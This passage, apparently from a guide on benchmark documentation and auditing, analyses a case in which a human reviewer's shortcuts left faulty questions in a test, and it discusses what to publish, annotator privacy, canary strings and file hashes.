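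That number alone is weak evidence against R5. If R5 had approved three-quarters of the benchmark, we would expect by chance that about nine of the 12 faults would be in items R5 approved. The auditor therefore also needs to know how many items each reviewer approved, which is in the item histories.

| | R5 | The other seven reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts reviewed | 112 | 688 |
| Drafts rejected | 2 (2%) | 298 (43%) |
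| Questions approved | 110 | 390 |
| Own answer matched the key | 110 | 360 |
| Own answer saved before opening the key | 6 | 382 |
| Median time per draft | 3 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Questions in the audit sample | 22 | 78 |
| Faulty questions in the audit sample | 9 (41%) | 3 (4%) |

R5 approved only 22 of the 100 sampled questions. If faults had nothing to do with the reviewer, the chance that at least nine of the 12 faulty questions would be among those 22 is about 1 in 26,000. The auditor would have been just as suspicious if any of the eight reviewers had shown this pattern, so the chance should be multiplied by eight, but that is still only about 1 in 3,300.

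R5 might still have received worse drafts than the other reviewers, but a single bad author can't be the cause, because the histories show that R5's nine faulty questions came from seven authors, whose other questions had few faults. The May 4 change in the guidelines also seems an unlikely cause. R5 reviewed only questions from the second delivery, after the change, but other people approved 28 of the sampled questions from that delivery, and only one of those is faulty.

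The times suggest that R5 usually opened the key first and then saved the same answer, which would explain why R5 matched the key on all 110 questions, including the nine that turned out to be faulty. Including R5 raised the reported agreement between reviewers' own answers and the key from 92 to 94 percent of questions.

The staffing record shows that R5 joined as a replacement on May 5, two months after the only training session. The vendor sent R5 only the guidelines, so R5 may have thought the job was to confirm that each key looked reasonable. Dishonesty is also possible, since reviewers earned $15 per draft however long they took. The auditor can't be sure which explanation is right, but the vendor clearly failed to train a replacement and should check whether it did the same on other projects.

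The client's acceptance sample missed the problem because it came entirely from the first delivery, which readers can tell only from the date. A report that the client had "checked 60 random questions and found two faults" would have been accurate, but readers would have assumed that the sample covered the whole benchmark.

The vendor could have found the problem in May without hiring outside experts. R5 rejected two drafts, but would have rejected about 49 at the other reviewers' rate of 43 percent. A quality lead who compared rejection rates each week would have noticed the difference within days. An auditor can make the same comparison only if the vendor kept the rejected drafts.

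The audit also reduces the rechecking needed to repair the benchmark. About 45 of R5's 110 questions (41 percent) are probably faulty, though with only 22 checked, the true share could be anywhere from 21 to 64 percent. The other reviewers' 390 questions probably contain about 15 faults. If experts recheck the 88 unsampled questions that R5 approved, and the charity corrects every fault found in the audit and the recheck, about 12 faulty questions should remain, or 2.4 percent of the benchmark. Without the histories, the charity would have needed to recheck about 300 of the 400 unsampled questions to do as well.

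### What to publish and what to keep confidential

The charity can publish the whole specimen record without revealing a test question or identifying a worker. Most projects can likewise safely publish details of their funding and access, along with head counts, pay rates, rejection counts and sample results. The charity can also publish the guidelines if it first replaces any worked examples that appear in the test.

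Some clients will object to publishing their guidelines because the guidelines reveal how they want their models to behave. This is a fair reason to keep guidelines for training data confidential, but a weak one for a public benchmark, because readers need to know the rules to interpret the scores. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that documentation can expose its creators to legal risk and reveal proprietary information. If a client withholds a field for such a reason, it should still list the field and mark it as withheld, so that readers don't assume nobody recorded the information.

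An auditor needs the questions and answer keys, the item histories, the rejected drafts and every individual answer. The auditor should sign a confidentiality agreement and work on a computer that the client controls and that logs what the auditor opens. The agreement should leave the auditor free to publish the result, including the number and type of faults, how they chose the sample and any records they requested but did not get.

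Even the auditor seldom needs anyone's name, because a code such as R5 is enough to connect a person's work across the project. The vendor, or preferably an independent third party, can keep the list that links codes to names and consult it only for a specific reason, such as a suspicion that R5 and R6 are the same person.

The third party can test that suspicion without revealing anyone's details by using a secret key to turn each contributor's payment details into a fixed code. Two accounts paid into the same bank account then have the same code, but the auditor can't work out the account number from it. The key is necessary because bank account numbers are short enough for a computer to try them all. This method won't catch someone who uses a different bank account for each identity.

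Descriptions of small groups can identify people even without names. Díaz and colleagues warn of this risk, and Tech Policy Lab recommends describing annotators only as a group and giving ranges when the group is small. This advice can conflict with thorough reporting. Kunilovskaya and colleagues reprint, as an example of comprehensive reporting, part of a 2023 paper that lists the ethnicities of 14 annotators hired through Upwork, including one from Flores and one from Sumatra. A colleague could probably recognize those two. If the dataset also listed each annotator's ethnicity with their labels, that colleague could find out how they had judged every comment.

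Updates to a dataset's documentation can also reveal personal details about annotators. Suppose the first version lists 14 annotators, one of them over 60, and the second lists 13, none over 60. Anyone who compares the two learns the age group of the person who left. The vendor can avoid this by using broad ranges from the start. It should also give each contributor a new code for every project, so that nobody can link one person's work across datasets. Contributors should know before they start which details the client will publish and which an auditor may see.

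Reuel and colleagues recommend protecting secret test questions by encrypting them or adding a unique string of characters to each file. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any file that contains it, and outsiders can test whether a model can recite it. The string protects the questions only if developers search for it and nobody copies the questions without it.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling whether the client changed the questions or the history after release. The client can let them check by publishing a cryptographic hash of each file on the day of release. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from the file's contents, and changing even one letter produces a different code. An auditor who later receives the files can recalculate the hashes and compare them with the published ones. Each file should include some random characters.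 Otherwise, someone could guess a short question and its answer and use the hash to confirm the guess.

A matching hash shows only that the record has not changed since release. If someone had logged R5's answers with false times before then, the hash would still have matched. The auditor would then have had to rely on the outside lawyers' answers and the low rejection rate, which are much harder to fake.
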